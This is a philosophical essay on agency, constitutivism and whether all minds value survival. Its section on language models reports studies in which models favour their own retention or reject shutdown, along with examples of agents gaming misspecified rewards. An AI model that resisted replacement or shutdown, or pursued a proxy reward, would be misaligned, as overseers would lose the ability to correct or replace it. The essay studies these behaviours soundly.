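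Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, sees a problem with using people's ability to reprogram themselves to argue that agency has no fixed nature. If that ability is what makes people special, then it looks like the nature of their agency. Walden proposes instead that agency is an essentially contested kind, like art. Artists keep making things that challenge earlier ideas of what art is, but an audience has to be able to recognise those things as art. Likewise, people who try out a new way of living depend on others to recognise it, as a French professor needs students and colleagues who treat her as one.

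On this account, nobody can prove that a particular aim or principle binds all agents, because someone may always invent a way of living that challenges it. That would undermine theories like Korsgaard's. But Walden thinks agents may be unable to opt out of the argument about what agency is, and that taking part means giving other people some say in how one lives. A morality based on mutual recognition might follow, though Walden only sketches how.

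The sketch applies to agents that choose their own programs and need others to recognise them. A paperclip maximiser is more like a member of Piltdown Man. It runs one program for as long as it lasts, and it needs raw materials more than it needs other agents. Walden could say that it lacks the special kind of agency that humans have, but the maximiser would still act for purposes.

Walden also worries about judging logical aliens by someone else's rules. Millgram suggested asking what job each field's methods do, but Walden objects that this judges everyone by an engineer's standards. He would rather have people from different fields criticise one another as critics discuss art, with judgements that don't follow from any fixed rule. This might help them talk, but only if they are willing to listen, and a mind needn't be willing to do that.

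### Thin and thick definitions

Definitions of desire involve the same trade-off as definitions of action. The behavioural account requires very little of a being. Satan, the crockery smasher and the radio machine all have desires on this account, and so does Radio Man if he is persistent enough, but it implies nothing about what they all want.

More demanding definitions of wanting can rule out some desires. According to *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, to want something is to lack something one needs, and what one needs depends on what makes something a good member of its kind. If a good human being has no need to hurt people, then Caligula doesn't strictly want to hurt them. But he still gives orders to hurt people, and his victims are in the same danger whether or not the cause of those orders is called a desire.

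A thick definition of mind could mark a useful distinction. If a machine can't see anything as good or respond to reasons, it may be pointless to blame it or argue with it, and people might owe it less. But using this definition to show that all minds are drawn to kindness also makes the claim cover fewer beings. The excluded beings could still predict, plan and gather resources, so knowing that a powerful machine isn't a mind would not help people much in judging whether it would spare them.

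Davidson's and Lewis's accounts fall somewhere in between. They require a being to make a fair amount of sense, which rules out a being that is confused about everything, but they easily allow a being to have a single appalling aim.

A thick definition of "mind" would do better if nothing could be highly capable without meeting it. Railton suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to ethics depend on each other. If that held for every kind of mind, it would be a reason to think that anything highly capable must meet the definition. But this would be a discovery about how capable minds work, which nobody could make by analysing the word "mind".

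## Whether a useful thing can come to be wanted for its own sake

Even a mind with very strange desires will usually find it useful to survive, and many minds will find it useful to cooperate. People often come to love things that were once only useful to them. If every mind did this with survival or cooperation, one of them might end up appealing to all minds for its own sake.

### What an ideal planner would give up

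An ideal planner would not change in this way. Suppose a machine runs a lighthouse and wants only to save ships. It saves 10 a year on average, and its owners offer to replace it with a new machine that would save 11. The old machine compares the two numbers and agrees to go. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, a system like this favours staying in operation only if

expected value of continuing > expected value of stopping

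The left side already includes everything that survival is useful for, so survival adds nothing more.

If the machine also valued its own survival as much as saving two ships a year, it would compare 12 with 11 and refuse. We can therefore test whether an agent wants something for its own sake by offering it an equally useful substitute. If the new machine also saved 10 ships a year, the first lighthouse machine wouldn't care which of them stayed, but the one that also valued its own survival would.

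### Money and virtue

Unlike the first machine, people can come to want a useful thing for its own sake. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But people associate it with the things it can buy, until they want the money itself. Their desire to have it can become stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing as their other desires fade.

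Suppose a miser washes up on Anna and Ben's island with a chest of coins. The coins can't buy anything there, but he counts them every night and would be very unhappy if he lost them. He still wants them after learning that they are useless, so by Hume's test money has become a final end for him.

Mill thought people could come to want virtue for its own sake in the same way. They originally wanted it only because it led to pleasure or protected them from pain, but they can come to feel that it is good in itself, as happens with power and fame. Mill wanted people to cultivate the love of virtue above all, because the love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others.

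Mill also believed that people want nothing except happiness, and tried to reconcile the two claims by saying that money and virtue can become parts of happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked whether the coins themselves were supposed to be part of a pleasant feeling, and accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends. This is a good objection to Mill's theory of happiness. If Mill answered that having the coins pleases the miser, the coins would seem to be a means to pleasure again. But the miser's attachment to his coins is real whether or not Mill's theory can explain it.

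Association works only in minds that learn by it, and on Mill's account they must also feel pleasure and pain. The lighthouse machine could notice that its survival had always gone together with saving ships, and feel nothing about it. Even among people, the result depends on experience. Mill says the desire for virtue is less universal than the desire for happiness, and that people who don't desire virtue will come to do so only by learning to associate doing right with pleasure or doing wrong with pain. A child whose parents punished every honest answer might learn to dread honesty.

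Mill also describes how habit can make a purpose outlast the desire behind it. Someone of settled virtue keeps promises without thinking about pleasure, even when keeping them hurts. But Mill distinguishes this from desire, since people can do out of habit what they no longer want to do. If Anna still hides her water every evening after Ben has left the island, hiding it may not appeal to her.

### Hunger and fear

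An animal can want something useful without ever wanting what it is useful for. Eating helps mice leave offspring, but a mouse eats because it is hungry, not because it wants offspring. Mice that felt hunger and fear left more young than mice that didn't, so these feelings spread without any mouse having to understand why. Likewise, couples who use contraception still want sex, and people enjoy sugar even when it is bad for them.

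Natural selection therefore makes it likely that evolved creatures will want many useful things for their own sake, though survival may not be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out that someone could have a strong instinctive desire for things that help them survive without consciously desiring survival itself. For example, a mouse that likes seeds and fears owls may have no attitude towards staying alive.

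Natural selection also favours survival only as far as it helps an animal's genes to spread. Many female octopuses, for example, stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die around when the eggs hatch. Bostrom noted that artificial minds need not share the desires of evolved ones.

### Feelings that other people can rely on

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that some feelings are useful because they stop people from calculating. Suppose a thief is considering stealing a $200 briefcase, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief can safely take it if he knows that the owner would go to court only when it pays, but he will probably leave it alone if he knows that the owner would be too angry to count the cost. Guilt can help people similarly, because someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner.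 Frank thought that others can often recognise such feelings, since they show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake.

This explains better than association does why some useful desires have to be final. If the owner's anger disappeared whenever revenge was unprofitable, it wouldn't deter anyone. Mill makes a related point when he says people should make the will to do right habitual partly because others need to be able to rely on their feelings and conduct.

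Gauthier, who recommended constrained maximisation, also thought that people can come to value fair cooperation for its own sake. If Anna had come to value working with Ben, she might keep carving his statue even after he hurt his hands and could no longer build her boat.

Frank's argument applies to minds that deal with others and whose feelings others can detect. A mind that is always alone gains nothing from being trustworthy, and one that could fake guilt perfectly would get the benefits of being trusted without feeling guilt. An ideal planner might give itself a new final end to win trust, as Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser did, but it could also make a promise credible by other means, such as leaving a deposit with a third party.

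Nor do credible feelings have to be kind ones. A gangster who is known to love revenge may find that people pay him promptly.

### Shortcuts for limited thinkers

A chess player can rarely see all the way to checkmate, so she relies on shortcuts, such as trying to keep her queen. The queen is still only a means, because a good player will sacrifice it if she sees that this wins the game. But a thinker that can't tell when a shortcut has stopped working may keep following it, and would then be hard to distinguish from one that wanted the means for its own sake.

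Engineers sometimes build such shortcuts into learning systems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains that systems often learn faster when rewarded for the means as well as the end, but shows that even a small reward for the means can have terrible results.

Their example has three states, which the following numbers illustrate. An agent waits for about 98 steps, spends one step at the means, where its reward is −1, and one step at the end, where its reward is 100, then goes back to waiting. It gets 99 every 100 steps, or 0.99 a step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly set the reward at the means to 5. The same cycle now gives 105, or 1.05 a step, but staying at the means gives 5 a step, so the agent stays there forever and never reaches the end. By the original standard, it loses 1 at every step.

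A machine can also mistake someone else's means for an end. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant tries to learn what she likes from that choice. If she loves vegetables, it should cook more of them, but if she chose them for her health, she might prefer a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a common method of learning from people's choices rewards the machine for whatever people expect to lead to good results, as if it were good in itself.

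Thorstad describes a similar result in an older experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent may never have wanted to open chests, since collecting keys had been enough to do well in training. In that respect, it is more like the hungry mouse than the miser. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on a very wide range of text would make such a crude mistake, because they can explain why collecting keys without opening chests is pointless.

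Shortcuts are most useful to minds that have to learn and decide with limited time and computing power, which probably includes every mind that will ever exist. But the shortcuts a mind needs depend on its surroundings, so a key collector and a chess player would share few of them. A possible mind with enough computing power would not need shortcuts at all.

### Self-preservation in language models

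Language models learn from text by people, who mostly want to live, so they might pick up a desire to survive without working out that survival is useful. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models released in 2024 and 2025. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor.

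Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended the new one when it played the successor. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 77.7%, and was above 40% for 13 of the models. This shows that the assigned role affected the advice. But a lawyer also argues for whichever client she has, without wanting that client to win for its own sake. The researchers accept that their measure doesn't reveal a model's underlying motives.

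Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, came closer to offering an equally useful substitute. They trained versions of five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned that "I" meant their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Others learned it meant the running process, the family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. The dialogues contained no desires or value judgements.

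Hao and Ho then asked each version whether to approve a plan to end one of these things, and specified that the plan would not affect how well the work was done. On average, the versions rejected ending whatever they had learned to call "I" 8 to 52 percentage points more often than the original models did. Those that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% of the time if an unrelated system would.

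Since the work would not suffer, these answers suggest a final aim more than an instrumental one. However, the models chose between options in imaginary situations, and may only have given answers that suited their description of themselves. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

If the models had a final aim, a small amount of training changed what it was about. "That I survive" could refer to one process or to a whole family of models. Two copies that identified with their shared weights might agree about the raft, since either copy's survival would preserve what each called "I". Copies that identified with their own running processes would be in the same position as Anna and Ben.

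No test can yet reliably tell whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) compared simple agents in a small grid world, some built to stay alive for its own sake and others to earn rewards that required staying alive. A statistical analysis of their movements separated the two groups perfectly, but it failed when Altman applied it to agents in a corridor. It also misclassified between 40% and 75% of the agents that only imitated a desire to survive for its own sake.

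*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it, but with serious limitations.

### Spinoza on striving to persist

If survival were already part of what every mind is, it wouldn't have to begin as a means. The Dutch philosopher Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), held that everything "endeavours to persist in its own being", and that this endeavour is the thing's essence. His argument is roughly this:

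1. The definition of a thing says what the thing is, and includes nothing that would destroy it.
2. Only an external cause can therefore destroy a thing.
3. Each thing expresses God's power in its own particular way.
4. Each thing therefore uses its power, as far as it can, to persist.

A burning candle and a time bomb seem to contradict Spinoza's claim that nothing can destroy itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could reply that they are not really single things, or that something external destroys them. But even if nothing strives to destroy itself, it doesn't follow that everything strives to persist, since a paperclip maximiser might strive only to make paperclips.

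Reading Spinoza's claim as a principle of inertia, on which a thing stays as it is unless something disturbs it, closes this gap but doesn't show that staying as it is appeals to the thing. The principle is also true of a stone, which finds nothing appealing. It also fits people badly, since they don't just resist change but try to learn more and live more fully.

Spinoza himself describes greedy people who think only of money and ambitious people who think only of fame. He considers them confused, but if they really want only money or fame, survival does not appeal to them for its own sake.

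The hardest case for Spinoza is a machine whose only final goal is its own permanent shutdown. He could say that this goal is not part of the machine's nature, because an engineer put it there. But an engineer also gave the lighthouse machine its goal of saving ships, and if that goal can be part of a machine's nature, so can the goal of shutting down.

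## Whether an agent can refuse the aims of agency

Suppose constitutivists are right that every action has a built-in aim, such as understanding oneself. Someone could admit to having that aim and still ask why they should care about it. In 2006 David Enoch turned this question into an objection to every theory that derives reasons from the nature of agency.

### The comparison with chess

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing her rook is the correct chess move, but she should get up and run. The argument is roughly this:

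1. The aim of chess determines which moves are good chess moves.
2. A player has a reason to make good chess moves only if she has a reason to play chess.
3. Agency is like chess in this respect.
4. The aim of agency therefore gives someone reasons only if they have a reason to be an agent.
5. Constitutivists can't derive that reason from the aim of agency, because they would be relying on the authority they are trying to explain.
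6. Constitutivism therefore can't explain where all reasons come from.

Enoch illustrates this with the shmagent, a being very similar to an agent but without the feature from which a constitutivist derives norms. Korsgaard might tell it that nobody can be an agent without trying to unify themselves. It replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent" (quoted in Ferrero 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*). It performs shmactions instead of actions and sees no reason to change.

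Enoch thinks that even if Korsgaard or Velleman has described action perfectly, nothing follows about what anyone should do until someone shows that there is a reason to be an agent.

Katsafanas could reject the second step. On his principle Success, the chess player does have a reason to advance her rook, but she has a much better reason to run. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) gives an example that is harder to explain this way. Suppose someone invents a game of stealing food from children and then can't stop playing it. She has the aim of the game, but that doesn't seem to give her any reason to steal the food. Constitutivists therefore need to show that agency is different from a game.

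### Whether one can stand outside agency

Ferrero argues that agency is special in two ways. It is the widest activity, since anyone who plays chess, builds a house or gives up chess is also acting. It is also "closed" under reflection, meaning that nobody can set it aside while deciding whether to engage in it. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is a waste of time, but someone considering whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent that joined the argument would therefore already be an agent.

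As Ferrero accepts, people can stop being agents by falling asleep or committing suicide. But someone deciding whether to die is still looking for a good enough reason, and will take suitable means to carry out whatever they decide. The same is true of the machine whose only final goal is its own shutdown. It uses its agency to stop being an agent, so it isn't a shmagent.

Ferrero also explains why constitutivists need an activity that nobody can stand outside. If they said that choosing between agency and shmagency belongs to a broader activity, "uberagency", with its own aim, one could imagine a being indifferent to uberagency, and so on forever.

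Enoch replied in 2011 that it doesn't matter whether anyone could consistently be a shmagent. As Paakkunainen recounts, Enoch imagined a philosopher who argues in a paper that nobody should write papers, because writing them is intellectually corrupting. The philosopher is inconsistent, but the argument could still be sound, and then everyone who writes papers would have a problem. Similarly, if the comparison with chess is right, it is a problem for constitutivism no matter who raises it.

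Paakkunainen thinks a shmagent could still ask whether agents have any reason to be agents. A being might be good at theoretical reasoning even if it never acted, like one of Strawson's Weather Watchers but interested in philosophy instead of the weather. It could ask the question without itself needing reasons for action.

Closure also does not guarantee stability. Ferrero distinguishes the two because agents who use the standards of agency to examine those same standards might find them unsatisfactory.

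Velleman's reply is about what the shmagent's question means. Nobody can answer "How does one win?" without knowing which game the speaker has in mind. On one reading of Velleman, "Why choose to be an agent?" similarly can't be answered without the aim of agency, because that aim makes choices correct or incorrect. But Paakkunainen points out that a player who will lose her home unless she loses a chess match has an excellent reason to play badly. The aim of chess determines how to win, but not which moves she should make. Velleman would have to show that questions about what to choose are more like questions about how to win than questions about which moves to make, which Enoch doubts.

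### Two ways of asking the question

Silverstein defends constitutivism but thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave only by doing something there, such as standing up, but which is still not a prison. His own defence depends on whether the question "Why be an agent?" is about an agent or about something else.

For someone who is already an agent, whether to remain one is an ordinary practical question. People face it when they wonder whether to have a general anaesthetic, or whether to jump on a grenade to save their comrades. The aim of agency might itself favour giving up agency. If that aim were pleasure, for example, people might sometimes do better by not deliberating, since those who pursue pleasure too keenly often miss it. Silverstein thinks this doesn't threaten the aim's authority, because a norm can recommend that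 people stop being subject to it and still have authority over those who are.

Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense when it is asked about something that isn't an agent. Nobody wakes up for a reason, because a sleeper can't yet do anything for a reason. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction, but saying so wouldn't show that such reasons exist, just as saying that rocks perform "ractions" wouldn't show that there are reasons for raction.

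Silverstein's defence relies on the constitutivist claim that to be a reason for action is just to be suitably related to action's built-in aim. If so, nobody can sensibly ask for a further reason to care about such reasons. But Enoch questions this claim, so the defence shows that constitutivism is consistent without showing that it is true. Paakkunainen adds that although an agent has to use its agency to decide whether to remain an agent, the right answer need not come from agency's aim. Similarly, astronomers need a telescope to find out whether a planet has moons, but the telescope's design doesn't determine whether it does.

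In *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, Hanson (2025) distinguishes two ways to escape a norm. A guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, but the rule may not matter. A chess player who ought to move her queen, but leaves to take an urgent phone call and never returns, hasn't broken a rule of chess, because its rules no longer apply to her. Hanson thinks this second kind of escape makes constitutivism better suited to norms of belief than to moral norms.

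Suppose a lifeguard takes a sleeping pill to avoid rescuing a swimmer. It would be absurd if she escaped all blame because she was no longer an agent. But a constitutivist can say that taking the pill was itself an action, so the norms of agency could forbid it. The rules of chess, by contrast, don't cover whether a player should answer the phone. This difference doesn't show, however, that the norms of agency would require her to save anyone.

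### Being unable to stop

Enoch denies that agents ought to pursue an aim just because they can't help having it. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) quotes him as saying that inferring "You should φ" from "You inescapably φ" is no better than inferring it from "You actually φ", where φ stands for any activity. His example is his own patriotism, which he thinks is unjustified. The flag and his country's tennis team still move him, and he has tried and failed to stop caring, but that doesn't show that he should care.

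Leffler thinks this misses Ferrero's point. Ferrero uses inescapability only to show that nobody can raise the question from outside agency, and doesn't claim that it creates reasons. That is a fair defence, but constitutivists who accept it still have to explain where the reasons come from.

### A reason that constitutivists may not need

Paakkunainen has a simpler answer to Enoch and argues that constitutivists don't need to show that we have a reason to be agents. A tomato is red because of how its surface reflects light, not because another red thing makes it red. Similarly, the nature of agency might explain why people have reasons to keep promises or avoid pain, even if there is no earlier reason to be an agent. If there were such a reason, it would need an explanation too.

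This is the best of the replies because it doesn't depend on whether shmagents are possible or what they can ask. Its point is that what is true of games like chess may not be true of agency. This answers an objection to constitutivism, but Paakkunainen accepts that constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency give people reasons when the standards of a food-stealing game don't.

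Paakkunainen sketches how constitutivists might show, as they must, that deliberating well as an agent is the same as simply deliberating well. People who deliberate well take account of the reasons they have. A good jewel thief deliberates well as a thief, but that is different from simply deliberating well. Suppose a theory of agency, supported on other grounds, implied that good agents give weight to exactly the considerations that people intuitively regard as reasons. Such a close match would probably not be an accident, and the best explanation might be that deliberating well as an agent and simply deliberating well are the same.

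The theories proposed so far don't clearly achieve this match. Velleman's theory, for instance, seems to give Caligula a reason to continue torturing people. The method also relies on people's intuitions about reasons, and other kinds of mind might have different intuitions.

### Minimal agents and Martians

Evan Tiffany, whose argument Leffler discusses, thinks constitutivists use "agency" in two senses. When they say nobody can escape it, they mean something minimal, such as being able to act for reasons. When they derive norms from it, they mean something much richer, such as a commitment to the categorical imperative. But the minimal kind may not be enough to yield those norms, and people may be able to do without the richer kind.

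Leffler replies that Tiffany's objection assumes there are two kinds of agency. Korsgaard would say that only one kind matters, and that anyone who can act for reasons is already committed to the categorical imperative. So Tiffany can't refute her just by describing a simpler kind of agent.

In his own objection, Leffler accepts Korsgaard's definition and asks about beings that don't satisfy it. He imagines Martians who do whatever they believe will satisfy their desires. They never act on principles that they could will everyone to follow, so Korsgaard wouldn't count them as agents. But they are intelligent and well informed, and they weigh facts that seem to count for or against a plan before reaching a conclusion. Leffler also imagines Saturnians, who are moved by single states that both represent the world and motivate them. Both groups seem to have reasons, and both could ask whether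 to become agents of Korsgaard's kind.

Silverstein would say that without the features that make someone an agent, the Martians would be more like squirrels, which do things but never for reasons. That is hard to believe of beings who can discuss their plans and change their minds when they hear a better argument. Korsgaard could instead say that Martians have reasons of another kind, but Leffler replies that we can imagine them as sophisticated as we like.

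The Martians act for purposes, so whoever is right about their reasons, they are agents in the ordinary sense, even if they aren't in Korsgaard's. A paperclip maximiser could be an agent of the same kind.

Smith's theory avoids this problem because it bases reasons on what an ideal agent would want, without requiring anyone to be ideal. Leffler asks why people should listen to an ideal adviser instead of a slightly less ideal one, who might be good enough. He imagines an adviser who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne, but who likes spaghetti bolognese better than any of them. The adviser's preferences are circular, like Clara's, but this wouldn't affect the choice of dinner as long as bolognese was available.

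Smith could say that better advice is preferable, other things being equal. But a small difference between advisers could greatly affect his conclusion. His ideal agents want to help others only because they must be as robust as possible. An adviser who was merely very good at getting what it wanted might have no such desire, and by that adviser's standard people would have no reason to help others. Leffler concludes only that defenders of constitutivism have to deal with these cases, not that the view is false.

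### How anyone can act badly

The more firmly a theory ties action to a standard, the harder it is to explain how people act wrongly. If behavior must meet the standard to count as action, someone who falls short hasn't acted, and so can't have acted badly. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (Lindeman 2017) cites Peter Railton's comparison with a metal sample. A chemist who discovers that the sample has atomic number 82 has found lead, not defective gold. By the same reasoning, Caligula's failure to meet the standard would show that he is not an agent, rather than that he is a wicked one.

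Velleman can answer that an action only has to aim at its goal, not achieve it. Korsgaard again replies that unity comes in degrees, and Katsafanas makes a similar point using houses. A plywood shack and a sturdy stone house are both houses, but the stone one is better. On this view, Caligula would still be an agent, but a less unified and therefore worse one.

Lindeman accepts that this allows for bad actions, but objects to the idea that a thing must be at least slightly good of its kind to belong to that kind. Someone can be a terrible spouse and still be married. *Threshold Constitutivism and Social Kinds* disputes this objection and notes that people collectively decide what it takes to belong to many of the kinds connected with intentional action. That is plausible for spouses, but if people also decided what it takes to be an agent, it would be hard to see why their decision should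 matter to an alien.

A minimum standard would also have an odd effect on the worst agents. Caligula would be open to criticism as he grew crueller, but only until he fell below the minimum and stopped being an agent.

*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* proposes a different solution, in which the categorical imperative is both a constitutive and a regulative rule. Constitutive rules make an activity what it is, as the rules of chess do, while regulative rules govern what people do within an activity, as speed limits govern driving. An autonomous agent can break the categorical imperative as a regulative rule of morality, but can't call it into question as a constitutive rule. This would explain how Caligula can be an agent and still act wrongly. But then the constitutive rule, which he can't escape, is compatible with torturing people, so the fact that he is an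 agent is not enough to show why he should obey the regulative rule that forbids torture.

### Being bound by a norm and being moved by it

A norm can apply to someone who has never heard of it, as a speed limit applies to a driver who missed the sign. This is different from a norm that an agent must accept on reflection, which is what Gewirth thought his principle was. A norm can also motivate an agent who neither accepts it nor has any reason to follow it, as patriotism motivates Enoch.

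To be intrinsically appealing, a course of action has to move the agent as a final end. The agent doesn't need a reason to take it or have to approve of wanting it. Enoch may find his team's victory appealing for its own sake while wishing he didn't.

His objection to constitutivism is therefore about reasons, and it could succeed without settling the question about appeal. If Velleman were right that every agent wants self-understanding for its own sake, it would appeal to every agent even if none of them had any reason to pursue it. On Smith's theory, by contrast, agents have reasons that may not appeal to them.

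Korsgaard's theory may offer both a norm and a motive, since on her view everyone who acts is guided by the categorical imperative at least slightly. But if Caligula can act while guided by it only slightly, it may motivate him too weakly to make mercy attractive. And it would not motivate a Martian, who could understand it perfectly well and go on making paperclips.
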